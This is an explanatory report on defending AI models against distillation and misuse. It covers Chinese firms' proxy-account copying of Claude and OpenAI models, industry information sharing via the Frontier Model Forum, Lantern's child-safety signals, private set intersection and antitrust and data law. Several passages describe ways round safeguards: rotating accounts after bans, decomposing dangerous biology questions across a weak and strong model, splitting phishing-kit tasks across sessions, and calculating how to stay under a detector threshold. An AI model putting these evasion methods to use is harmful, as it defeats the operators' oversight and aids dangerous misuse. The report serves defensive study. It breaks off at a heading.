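Finding the account behind an abusive agent achieves little if its owner can switch to another account the same day. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, several Chinese AI companies did this on a large scale in 2026. They reached American models through proxy services that ran thousands of accounts at once, and at least one company continued after a mass ban. Six American AI operators have agreed to share information about such threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but there is almost no public evidence of how well this works.

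### The distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually more capable one. Companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from copying their models this way.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges (one request and its answer) to them: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's September report described further campaigns, including one by Alibaba that was the largest the company had measured.

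| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts that Anthropic mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not stated |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
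| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

These totals include only exchanges that Anthropic noticed and could link to a company, so they don't show how much it missed. The increase from 16 million exchanges for three companies in February to about 190 million for the five in the table could reflect more copying, better detection or both.

The trade site TechInformed reported after the February disclosure that none of the three accused companies had responded publicly or answered requests for comment. OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot of a separate campaign in September. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, asked Moonshot for comment but reported no answer, and noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain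 Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

The US government supports the accusations. A joint advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The advisory is not reliable in every detail. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

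### How proxy services supply accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so anyone in China who wants to use Claude needs an intermediary. Proxy services, known as "transfer stations", open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. They also use API keys stolen from companies and individuals. They spread their customers' requests across these accounts, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once.

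Several organisations can use the same network. Anthropic found that some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Another network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to notice. Anthropic also investigated a single account that sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was writing a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

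A shared blocklist therefore has no good item to list:

| Item on the list | How a proxy service replaces it | Who else the listing could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Opens another disposable one | Hardly anyone |
| IP address | Switches to another household's connection | That household and others who share the address |
| Payment card | Uses another virtual or stolen card | The owner of a stolen card |
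| API key | Uses another stolen key | The company or person it belongs to |
| Account | Opens another | The proxy service's other customers |

The items that identify an abuser most precisely are also the easiest for the abuser to replace. A stolen API key is the most troublesome entry. The operator has to block the key, but the name, email address and card on the account belong to the victim. If the operator shared those details without an explanation, other companies would list an honest customer. The entry would need a label showing that the account owner was a victim, and companies often omit such context from the data they exchange.

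The text of the requests can also point to the wrong people. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed conversations between their users and their own models into Claude. Those conversations contained the names and email addresses of hundreds of people who had probably never opened a Claude account. Software that collected every email address in the suspicious traffic would have picked up these victims instead of the organisers.

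Per-account usage limits do not solve the problem either. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each, which should be noticeable. But the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's ten-day operation relayed almost 300,000 requests, fewer than six per account per day. In the campaign that OpenAI reported, 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts over two days, an average of two a day each, which is fewer than an ordinary customer sends.

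Some copying requires no account, because a company can buy transcripts of other people's exchanges with a model. Banning the buyer's accounts does not prevent this. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of exchanges with Claude from data vendors, which had collected them through apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its purpose was to harvest exchanges.

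### What happened after bans

Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. Anthropic does not say when this happened or how long the move took, but the ban appears to have reduced Alibaba's total traffic only slightly. Alibaba made 151 million exchanges over three months, an average of about 1.6 million a day, which is more than half the peak rate. Losing a whole day of traffic at the peak would have reduced the total by only about 2%.

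A smaller operator recovered almost as easily. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that gave virus researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its traffic. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The platform's users continued to reach Claude through partner services that do not retain customers' data.

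The advisory from the three US agencies describes software that switches routes automatically when an operator blocks one, so the abuser doesn't need to notice the ban. Spammers exploit the same weakness in email blocklists when they abandon an address after two minutes. They lose a machine, though, whereas a proxy service that has prepared its next accounts loses only an email address and a card number.

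Bans can still raise an abuser's costs. OpenAI reported in November that it was banning thousands or tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and said it aimed to leave distillers with less material, obtained more slowly and at a higher cost. It has not shown how well the bans work. A useful test would compare the daily volume of suspicious traffic before and after each wave of bans, including traffic from accounts that appeared soon afterwards.

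Changing the service itself may work better than banning accounts, because people can't get around the change by opening a new account. The July campaign against OpenAI depended partly on a bug that let people extract reasoning the company wanted to hide, so OpenAI fixed the bug as well as banning the accounts. Zhipu stopped trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities after Anthropic's safeguards made the attempt less productive. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. Anthropic's defence had moved part of the abuse to a competitor, which is a good reason to tell the competitor about it.

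### Tracing accounts to an organisation

Because proxy accounts are easy to replace, Anthropic tries to identify the company behind them instead of banning them one by one. If it can show that hundreds of accounts are used on behalf of the same company, it can ban them together and watch for the company's next pool of accounts. The company's staff, projects and training needs change more slowly than its email addresses.

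A single request rarely shows that it is part of a coordinated campaign. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which anyone might write. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent their traffic at coordinated times. Request metadata led Anthropic to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans.

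In some cases, other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors, so sharing has probably already helped with attribution. But Anthropic describes this evidence without publishing it, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions.

Linking accounts also makes mistakes larger, because one false link can harm many customers instead of one. Shared proxies and payment cards are weak evidence that accounts belong to the same operation, because a student in Shanghai who wants help with an essay may use the same proxy service as Alibaba. The student breaks Anthropic's regional rule but is not copying the model, so a list that labeled every account in the network a distiller would be wrong about them.

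Anthropic can also make accounts harder to replace by requiring suspicious customers to verify their identity. In February it announced stricter checks for student accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters most often exploited. Checking every new customer would stop more proxy accounts, which can now operate for some time before they attract suspicion, but it would burden honest customers, whom suspicion-based checks leave alone. The virus platform's return under new identities suggests that a determined operator can obtain enough of them, at least for accounts that Anthropic has not yet chosen to check.

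In early November, OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. On November 8, many ChatGPT users complained on social media that they had lost their accounts, some without notice. Most of the complaints seemed to come from people who had resold access, shared accounts or bought subscriptions in countries where they were cheaper, but some users said they had only used the service themselves. OpenAI had not explained the bans by that evening. The complaints cannot show how many bans were mistaken, since people who broke the rules may also deny it. In an earlier case, OpenAI restored a security researcher's account after 11 days and apologised.

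The US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, which avoids a ban. A distiller who doesn't notice has no reason to switch accounts. But an innocent customer under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing why, and could not appeal. These errors would not appear in the appeal figures, which are the only public evidence of wrongful bans. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, so innocent customers may be the most likely to be fooled.

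### Misuse split over sessions and accounts

Distillation leaves a large trail, but someone who wants help with a single harmful project leaves a much smaller one and can divide it over several conversations. Two studies measured how much this helps an abuser.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that weak models got wrong and strong, safety-trained models refused to answer. They then had a weak model without safeguards break each question into innocent-looking parts, send the parts to a strong model and combine the answers. On the 50 biology questions, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly, while the weak model answered 50.6% correctly with GPT-5's help, using the best version of this method. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3.0% and 46.0%. Some of the correct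 answers may be lucky guesses, but the weak model had scored close to chance without help.

Ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, worked about as well as the divided questions on several models. But the divided questions were much harder to detect with software that examined one prompt at a time. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend that operators examine a user's past requests together and block the user if there is enough evidence of misuse.

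Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested two practical tasks, making a phishing kit and assembling a petrol bomb, on nine models in 1,080 runs. An attempt counted as successful if it produced at least half of the necessary parts. The success rate was 18.7% when the user asked for everything in one message, 26% when they asked step by step in one conversation, and 37.4% when each step went to a new session. Splitting the task did not make two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, noticeably more vulnerable. The two tasks are a narrow basis for a general estimate, and an AI model judged the results.

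#### What linking sessions gains

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a running list of the parts of known harmful projects that each user has obtained across sessions, rather than inferring the user's intentions. These parts might be a fake login page, a persuasive email or a program that sends emails. Magnet raises an alarm when the list contains a chosen share of any project's parts. Even a thousand harmless sessions in between make no difference, because Magnet never removes a part from the list. In Isak and Dressman's comparison, a method that keeps a compressed summary of past sessions lost accuracy when ordinary sessions diluted the evidence, and also when an attacker filled the history with duplicates.

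Parts stay on the list permanently, so honest customers may also accumulate them over time. A web developer, for example, has ordinary reasons to make login pages and email programs. The operator can require more parts before raising an alarm, but that makes it easier for an abuser to stay below the limit.

#### How account rotation undoes it

Both studies assume that the operator can follow one user under one identifier. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change accounts, and Isak and Dressman leave that problem for later work. Its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a project has *n* parts and the detector raises an alarm when one account has obtained *k* of them, where *k* is at least 2. An abuser can collect *k* − 1 parts with each account without causing an alarm, so

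accounts needed = *n* ÷ (*k* − 1), rounded up

If an alarm goes off when one account requests three parts of a phishing kit, an abuser can split a four-part kit between two accounts without triggering it. A 20-part project with an alarm at five parts takes five accounts, which is very few for a customer of a proxy service that has thousands. The malware developer whom OpenAI caught used each account for only one conversation, and so would have stayed under any limit above one.

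Proxy services also cause false alarms. If one reseller account carries requests from a developer who needs a login page, a shop that needs a marketing email and a student who needs a program for sending messages, Magnet would list all three under one user and flag them as parts of a phishing kit. An operator that sees only the account cannot distinguish this from a real case.

To correct both errors, operators have to group requests by something other than the account. Grouping them by near-identical prompts, shared payment cards and coordinated timing worked against DeepSeek, but a distiller has to send thousands of similar requests. Someone assembling a phishing kit may send four unrelated ones, so operators are likely to find organised distillation more easily than small-scale misuse.

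An abuser can also split the work across different companies' models. In one campaign, Zhipu copied another American operator's top model and used Claude mostly to grade that model's answers. Neither operator could see the whole process from its own logs.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all the members had signed a voluntary agreement. It covers three kinds of information:

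- Flaws that make models unsafe, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to get unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. Members can share the names of suspected abusers, their methods and indicators.
- Capabilities that could cause great harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

Only the information about threats resembles a shared blocklist, and its scope is narrow. It covers accounts that a proxy service opened under false identities, but probably not an ordinary romance scam by a customer with a real name and a valid card, even though the scam breaks every member's rules.

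The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, allows members to use shared data to improve their detection systems, build profiles of abusers, fix weaknesses and test models, but only for safety and security purposes. The list doesn't mention suspending a customer because of another member's report. A member may be free to suspend the customer after its own investigation. Thomas and colleagues gave Google's services roughly the same advice about using each other's data.

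#### What the Forum has reported

Eight months after the signing, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how exactly the agreement was being used. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that members had "successfully shared" information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had improved their safeguards. The Forum had also used the channel to develop guidance on biology and hacking requests that can serve good or bad purposes. It planned a trial with companies outside the Forum, starting with other developers of the most advanced models.

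Information sharing about distillation became public in April. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, describes this as a plan that the companies announced, but Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which also lists the body's news, has no announcement from April.

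The clearest public example came in September, when OpenAI told the Forum about the July campaign and said that other companies' models had the same weakness. The campaign began with little activity in the first week of July and reached 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when OpenAI stopped it after about four weeks. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* emphasises that the operators did not break its encryption or get into its database. Sharing therefore mattered, because other members could not have found the problem by looking for an ordinary break-in.

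This case could show whether companies share information quickly enough for it to be useful. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited the same kind of weakness in Claude during campaigns between May and July. If Anthropic knew of it in June and told the Forum, OpenAI could have fixed its own version before most of the July activity. If OpenAI found it first, a warning could have helped Anthropic, which was still introducing new defences in September. Neither company says when it discovered the weakness or told the others.

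#### What the Forum has not published

The Forum does not appear to have published any figures on the exchange by early December 2026. There is no public information on how many indicators members have shared, how soon after first noticing abuse they shared them, or how many accounts other members found as a result. Nor is it known whether all six members contribute, or how often a shared indicator led to an innocent customer. The May brief calls the first year's results promising and mentions "concrete safety and security improvements" but does not describe any.

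The Forum has reasons to be cautious about publishing what its members share, because details could show abusers what members can detect. With only six members, even a total might reveal one company's problems to its competitors. The number of shared indicators would be a poor measure of success anyway. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Meserole, the Forum's director, told a congressional subcommittee that such channels should focus on "signal rather than volume", and asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export law allow companies to share.

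Members could measure the benefit of sharing indicators without revealing their methods. Each could calculate what share of the accounts it banned in a given month matched an indicator that another member had shared before the ban. Unlike Thomas and colleagues' test at Google, this would leave out warnings that came too late. The share could be well above the 14% they found, because proxy services sell access to several companies' models at once. It could be close to zero if the services use separate cards and addresses for each company. Members could also review a random sample of the matches by hand to estimate how many led to innocent customers.

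Even a fast and accurate exchange among the six would leave gaps. The US agencies report that Chinese companies also copied Grok, whose maker does not belong to the Forum. They also report that these companies reach models through cloud providers and aggregators, which offer many companies' models in one place and can hide who sent a request. The agencies want cloud providers and aggregators to compare their records with the operators'. The Forum's planned trial with outside companies would begin with other model developers, so the aggregators, which know more about who sent each request, would have to wait.

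## Sharing signals about individual accounts, from Lantern to AI operators

The Frontier Model Forum publishes no figures on what its members exchange, but Lantern, a similar programme for child safety, does. It lets online platforms tell each other about accounts that break their child-safety rules, and every recipient has to check a tip before acting on it. AI operators could share data about other abusers in the same way and would find some of them. However, most of the data is either easy for an abuser to change or common to many innocent people, so a match is a good reason to review an account but seldom enough to justify closing it.

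### How Lantern works

The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies that works against child sexual exploitation online, launched Lantern in 2023 after a two-year pilot. Its *Lantern transparency report 2025* reports 31 members at the end of 2025, including 28 technology companies and three financial institutions. Lantern runs on Meta's ThreatExchange.

A signal is information that may help another company find abuse. It can be an email address or username, a web address, a hash of an image or video, a keyword, or a prompt that someone gave to an AI model. Before uploading a signal, a company must review the case by hand and attach at least one tag from a shared list of violations. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, the company must also state how severe the violation was, and may add context where the law allows.

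In a 2025 case, Meta investigated a man who was sharing abuse material and appeared to be paying for access to children. It reported the case to the authorities and uploaded signals to Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to find and close 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of such material. Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts. According to the Tech Coalition, the payments would have been hard to recognise without the context from Meta.

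A company that receives a Lantern signal has to investigate and may act only if it finds a violation of its own rules. One reason is that a username on one service may belong to somebody else on another. Companies also define violations differently, especially grooming, which has no standard definition, and the recipient lacks the evidence held by the company that sent the signal.

### What the figures show

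| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members enrolled during or at the end of the year | 26 | 31 |
| Members whose results the report includes | 10 | 26 |
| Signals shared | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Signals that were account information | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Accounts that recipients acted on | 102,082 | 31,504 |

The number of signals more than tripled, but the number of accounts acted on fell by 69%, even though more companies reported results. (Another page of the 2025 report gives 31,485 accounts.) The Tech Coalition warns that year-to-year changes partly reflect how companies track their results, but a likelier cause of the fall is that members shared 87% less account information. Nearly all the growth in signals came from web addresses and hashes, which are more useful for finding content than for finding people. In 2026, the coalition wants to reverse the decline in account information and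 get members to share more recent events, because recipients have often already dealt with older ones.

Lantern's precision can't be calculated from these figures. Recipients acted on about 4.5 accounts for every account signal shared that year, which is possible because one signal can lead to several accounts and a shared link can lead to everyone who posted it. The closest thing to a precision figure comes from a 2024 trial in which one platform sent another the usernames of confirmed offenders, and the second platform investigated and acted on 73.5% of them. The Tech Coalition does not say how many usernames were sent or what happened with the rest, which may have belonged to innocent people or to offenders who had done nothing on the second platform.

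Only 15 of Lantern's 31 members uploaded signals in 2025, up from eight the year before. Five members used a direct connection between Lantern and their own software, and 22 used a web interface, so most of the sharing is still manual.

### Criticisms of Lantern, and the replies

Before the launch, the Tech Coalition hired BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, to examine the risks. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) warned that a company could upload a mistaken signal, that other companies would have less context for noticing the mistake, and that an innocent person could then lose accounts on several platforms. BSR expected such errors to harm some groups more than others. For example, LGBTQ people have been accused of grooming for discussing sexual orientation.

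Most participants checked signals by hand, but BSR's most worrying finding was that others might skip this safeguard and act on signals automatically. Small companies are the most likely to do so, because they may not have the staff to review every signal.

Outsiders cannot check how often this happens. Lantern is closed to researchers, charities and governments, and one member in 2024 declined to let the Tech Coalition publish its name. The legal scholar evelyn douek has similarly objected that nobody outside knew what was in a shared database of terrorist images and videos, and that people whose posts it affected had no remedy. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* adds that companies may gradually extend such databases to purposes that are harder to justify.

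The Tech Coalition replied to BSR that it had carried out nine of its 19 recommendations and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. Companies now have to complete yearly training and a compliance review. One failed in 2024 and had to leave, and in 2025 every member due for review passed. Members must also offer users an appeal and remove signals that no longer apply.

These rules address the concern about errors better than the concern about secrecy. The Tech Coalition promised only to explore whether outside audits and access for researchers were possible, and its 2025 report describes no independent check of the signals. Caution is reasonable because offenders could learn from the database how companies detect them, and giving more people access might attract more government demands. Three members had already received requests for information related to Lantern in 2024. But an auditor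 could examine a random sample of signals under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the error rate.

Removals do not measure the error rate either. Members withdrew 44,210 signals in 2025, but this total includes signals that had expired. Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it, so a recipient that finds a mistake can give feedback but cannot correct the database.

### Which indicators AI operators could share

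In 2026, Lantern plans to bring together its members that offer AI services to improve how they share signals about child abuse. A list for other kinds of misuse would need indicators that abusers find hard to change and that rarely match innocent people, and none of the obvious candidates does well on both.

| Indicator | How easily an abuser changes it | Innocent people who may share it |
|---|---|---|
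| Email address | In minutes, for free | Hardly anyone, unless a thief has taken over the address |
| Payment card | Easily with virtual or stolen cards, less easily with a card in the abuser's own name | Family members, colleagues, the owner of a stolen card |
| IP address | In seconds, through a residential proxy | A household, or everyone behind a mobile network's shared address |
| Device | Fairly easily, by resetting the browser or renting another machine | Families, schools, and people whose devices look identical |
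| Organisation name | At once on a sign-up form, more slowly if the operator checks company registers | All its employees, and organisations with similar names |
| Prompt pattern | Easily for a single request, at some cost for thousands of similar ones | Anyone with the same ordinary task or the same copied template |

An email address is the most precise indicator, but sharing it will mostly catch careless abusers. Some skilled hackers do reuse addresses, as shown by the match that led OpenAI to the phishing group described by Proofpoint and Volexity. Sharing only the domain would catch more abusers, but a domain such as gmail.com is useless, and even disposable-address services have honest customers who want to avoid advertising.

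A payment card is harder to replace, but many companies leave card numbers to a payment processor and store only a substitute code that differs between merchants. Two operators might therefore be unable to compare cards unless the processor did it for them.

Entries for IP addresses would have to expire within a few days. Operators can recognise a device by combining details such as the browser version, screen size and installed fonts. But two new phones of the same model can look alike, and a program that calls a model from a rented server has no browser to examine. Requiring two matching indicators would reduce errors if the two were independent, but an IP address and a device often are not, because a family may share both.

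An organisation's name lasts longest, which is why Anthropic tries to trace accounts to a company. But putting the name on a shared list would make every employee a suspect, and an organisation can hide its name behind a shell company, as MiniMax did. The name is therefore more useful to an investigator than to software that matches accounts against a list.

A prompt pattern describes what the abuser is doing, so it can still match after the abuser changes accounts. Anthropic's method for finding tweets written in batches of exactly 50 is an example. Operators would do better to share a description of the pattern than the prompts themselves, which may contain other people's personal details. Another operator would still have to test the description on its own traffic, because a pattern that is rare at one company may be common at another.

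### Matching without handing over the list

If operator A simply sends operator B its list of banned customers, B learns about many people who have never used B's service. Two common methods limit this.

The simpler one is to exchange hashes. A replaces each email address with its hash, and B hashes its own customers' addresses and looks for matches. This hides little, because anyone with the list can hash guesses until one matches. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and one graphics card can hash them all in seconds. A payment card has 16 digits, but the first six to eight identify the bank and the last is a check digit, so a guesser who knows the bank has at most a billion combinations to try. For email addresses, the guesser can use huge leaked collections.

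Operators can mix a secret key into each hash, which stops outsiders from guessing what was hashed but doesn't stop members, who all know the key. An email address written with and without a capital letter gives two unrelated hashes, so members first have to agree on a standard form.

Private set intersection methods let two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. In one classic version, party A chooses a secret number *a* and party B chooses a secret number *b*. Both use the same public rule to turn an email address into a number *h*, and do all their arithmetic modulo a large prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it.

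1. B calculates *h*^*b* for each of its customers and sends the results to A.
2. A raises each result to the power *a* and returns them in the same order.
3. A calculates *h*^*a* for each entry on its own list, shuffles the results and sends them to B.
4. B raises these to the power *b* and looks for values that also appear in the answers from step 2.

The values agree for anyone on both lists, because

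(*h*^*a*)^*b* = (*h*^*b*)^*a*

B cannot test guesses against A's list by itself because it does not know *a*, and there is no known practical way to work out *a* from the numbers it receives. A cannot identify B's customers for the same reason.

Each side still learns roughly how long the other's list is, so A learns roughly how many customers B has. B also learns which of its customers A has banned. This is the purpose of the exchange, but it is sensitive information. B could cheat by adding people who are not its customers, such as job applicants or a rival's staff, to find out whether A had banned them. A can make this harder by limiting how many entries B may submit and how often.

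Another version reveals only the number of matches, which operators could use to measure how many abusers they have in common before deciding whether a list is worth building. None of these methods makes a list more accurate. A match alone may also be harder to question than an ordinary report, because B doesn't learn why A banned the account unless A attaches a reason.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Operator B has 1,000 abusive customers, and operator A offers B its list of banned accounts.

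| Step | Abusers remaining |
|---|---|
| Abusive customers at B | 1,000 |
| Those who also used A (20%) | 200 |
| Those whom A had banned (half) | 100 |
| Those who reuse a matching indicator (60%) | 60 |

The list's coverage is the product of the three shares:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.06, or 6%

Better matching alone could raise this to at most 10%, because A has banned only 100 of B's abusers. A larger overlap would help more. If 80% of B's abusers had also used A because they reached both companies through the same proxy services, B would find 240 of them.

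Now suppose that 200 innocent customers of B are also on A's list, because A banned them by mistake or because they share an address or card with someone it banned. They have no reason to change their details, so all 200 match. Only 60 of B's 260 matches are abusers, so the precision is 23%. If B banned every match, it would lose more than three innocent customers for each abuser.

The result depends on which indicators B accepts. Suppose that 150 of the innocent customers and ten of the abusers match only by IP address. If B ignores those matches, it is left with 50 abusers and 50 innocent customers, a precision of 50%.

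B can also investigate all 260 accounts. If its staff confirm 50 of the abusers and mistake ten innocent customers for abusers, 83% of its bans are correct. The review takes 65 hours at 15 minutes per account, which a large operator can easily staff. A small operator that receives such lists from several companies every week may be tempted to skip the review.

The figure of 60 abusers also overstates B's gain, because B may have already caught some of them and others may have finished what they came to do before A's list arrived. Lantern counts only actions beyond those of the company that uploaded the signal, and in 2026 it plans to separately record matches that recipients had already dealt with. AI operators would need both figures to know whether their list was useful.

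### The law in December 2026

#### US antitrust law

The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an information exchange against its harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of their benefits. Companies can defend an exchange of security data much more easily than a promise to ban anyone another member bans, which would resemble a boycott. Lantern lets each member decide for itself whether to ban an account, which therefore gives companies some legal protection as well as protecting users.

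Companies now have less official antitrust guidance. The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, and asked for views on new ones in February 2026. They had earlier withdrawn health care statements that described some information sharing they would not challenge (DLA Piper, 2026). A company can ask the agencies about a specific plan, but according to Just Security an answer often takes months, which is too slow during an attack.

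Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. The International Center for Law & Economics quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needed special protection.

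*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July to give AI companies an antitrust exemption for sharing threat information. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. The proposal has become linked to a more contentious request from AI companies for permission to slow development together, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Exchanging stolen card numbers raises far fewer concerns about competition than agreeing on when to release products, but Congress may not treat the two separately.

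#### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers limited legal protection, including against antitrust claims, according to APPA, an association of public electricity utilities. To qualify, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

The Act would probably cover only part of an AI operator's list. It would probably cover a server used for hacking or an account that uses a stolen API key, but probably not a romance scammer who pays with a valid card, because the scam targets people rather than a computer system.

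The protection may also end soon. The Act expired on September 30, 2025, but Congress revived it that November and has since extended it for short periods. The current extension runs until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want one until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul has insisted that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If the Act lapses again, sharing will still be legal, but companies will lose this protection and their lawyers may advise them to share less.

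#### EU data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to customers in the EU wherever the operator is based. Email addresses and card details are personal data, and IP addresses usually are. Hashing this data does not by itself exempt it from the law, particularly when the recipient can match the hashes to its own customers.

An operator needs a legal basis for sharing such data. Preventing fraud and protecting networks can count as a "legitimate interest", but the operator must weigh that interest against the customer's rights and share no more than necessary. It must also keep the data accurate and, with some exceptions, tell people where it got information about them. The regulation restricts records of criminal offences more strictly, which could matter for a list that labels people as fraudsters.

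Customers also have a right not to face a purely automated decision that affects them significantly. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, because lenders relied heavily on its scores. By the same reasoning, a listing that other operators routinely followed might count as an automated decision. The risk would be much lower if the recipient actually reviewed each match instead of having an employee approve them all.

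### The case for sharing

Abusers use several companies' models, as the Kenyan propagandist and Zhipu did, and one company's ban or safeguards can send them to another. Unless the companies warn each other, each has to find the same abuser on its own, and people may be harmed in the meantime.

Sharing could help small operators most, because they cannot afford large investigation teams. BSR made the same point about Lantern but cautioned that a small company still needs staff to use the signals. Online safety workers interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) called for platforms to share signals in real time, and hoped that attacks using AI would push companies to cooperate.

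The strongest evidence for Lantern comes from individual cases. Signals from the streaming service Twitch led Meta to a children's football coach in Britain who was allegedly exploiting several boys, and police later arrested him. Western Union says it gets very few leads on sexual extortion from law enforcement, so Lantern's signals are particularly useful to it. A payment company can seldom see why people send money, just as Anthropic could not see what the dating apps promised their users. An AI operator may gain more from a company that holds a different part of the evidence than from another AI operator.

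### The case against shared bans

#### Exclusion from several services at once

A mistaken ban does less harm when the customer can go elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six operators wrongly bans one customer in 1,000, and that their mistakes are independent. Someone who uses all six has practically no chance of losing all of them. If every operator automatically copied the others' bans, one mistake anywhere would be enough, and the chance would be

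1 − 0.999^6 ≈ 0.6%, or about one in 170

A programmer or small company that has built its product on these models could lose its livelihood this way. Independent review prevents most such cases, but only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the company that made the listing. Reviewers may find it safer to ban an innocent customer than to keep one whom a competitor has already called dangerous.

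#### Weak appeals

Few banned customers appeal even when only one company is involved. If company B acts on a tip from company A, the customer may not know that A was involved. B may not have A's evidence, and A can say that the decision was B's. The Tech Coalition requires members to handle appeals and withdraw signals that no longer apply, but its report does not describe any duty on recipients to reopen past decisions.

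Credit reporting in the United States offers a better model. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report has to name the agency that supplied it, and the agency has to investigate if the person disputes an entry. AI operators could adopt the same rules and send each correction to everyone who received the listing. Naming the source would sometimes warn a real abuser, so operators might need to delay the notice while an investigation continues.

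#### Power over competitors

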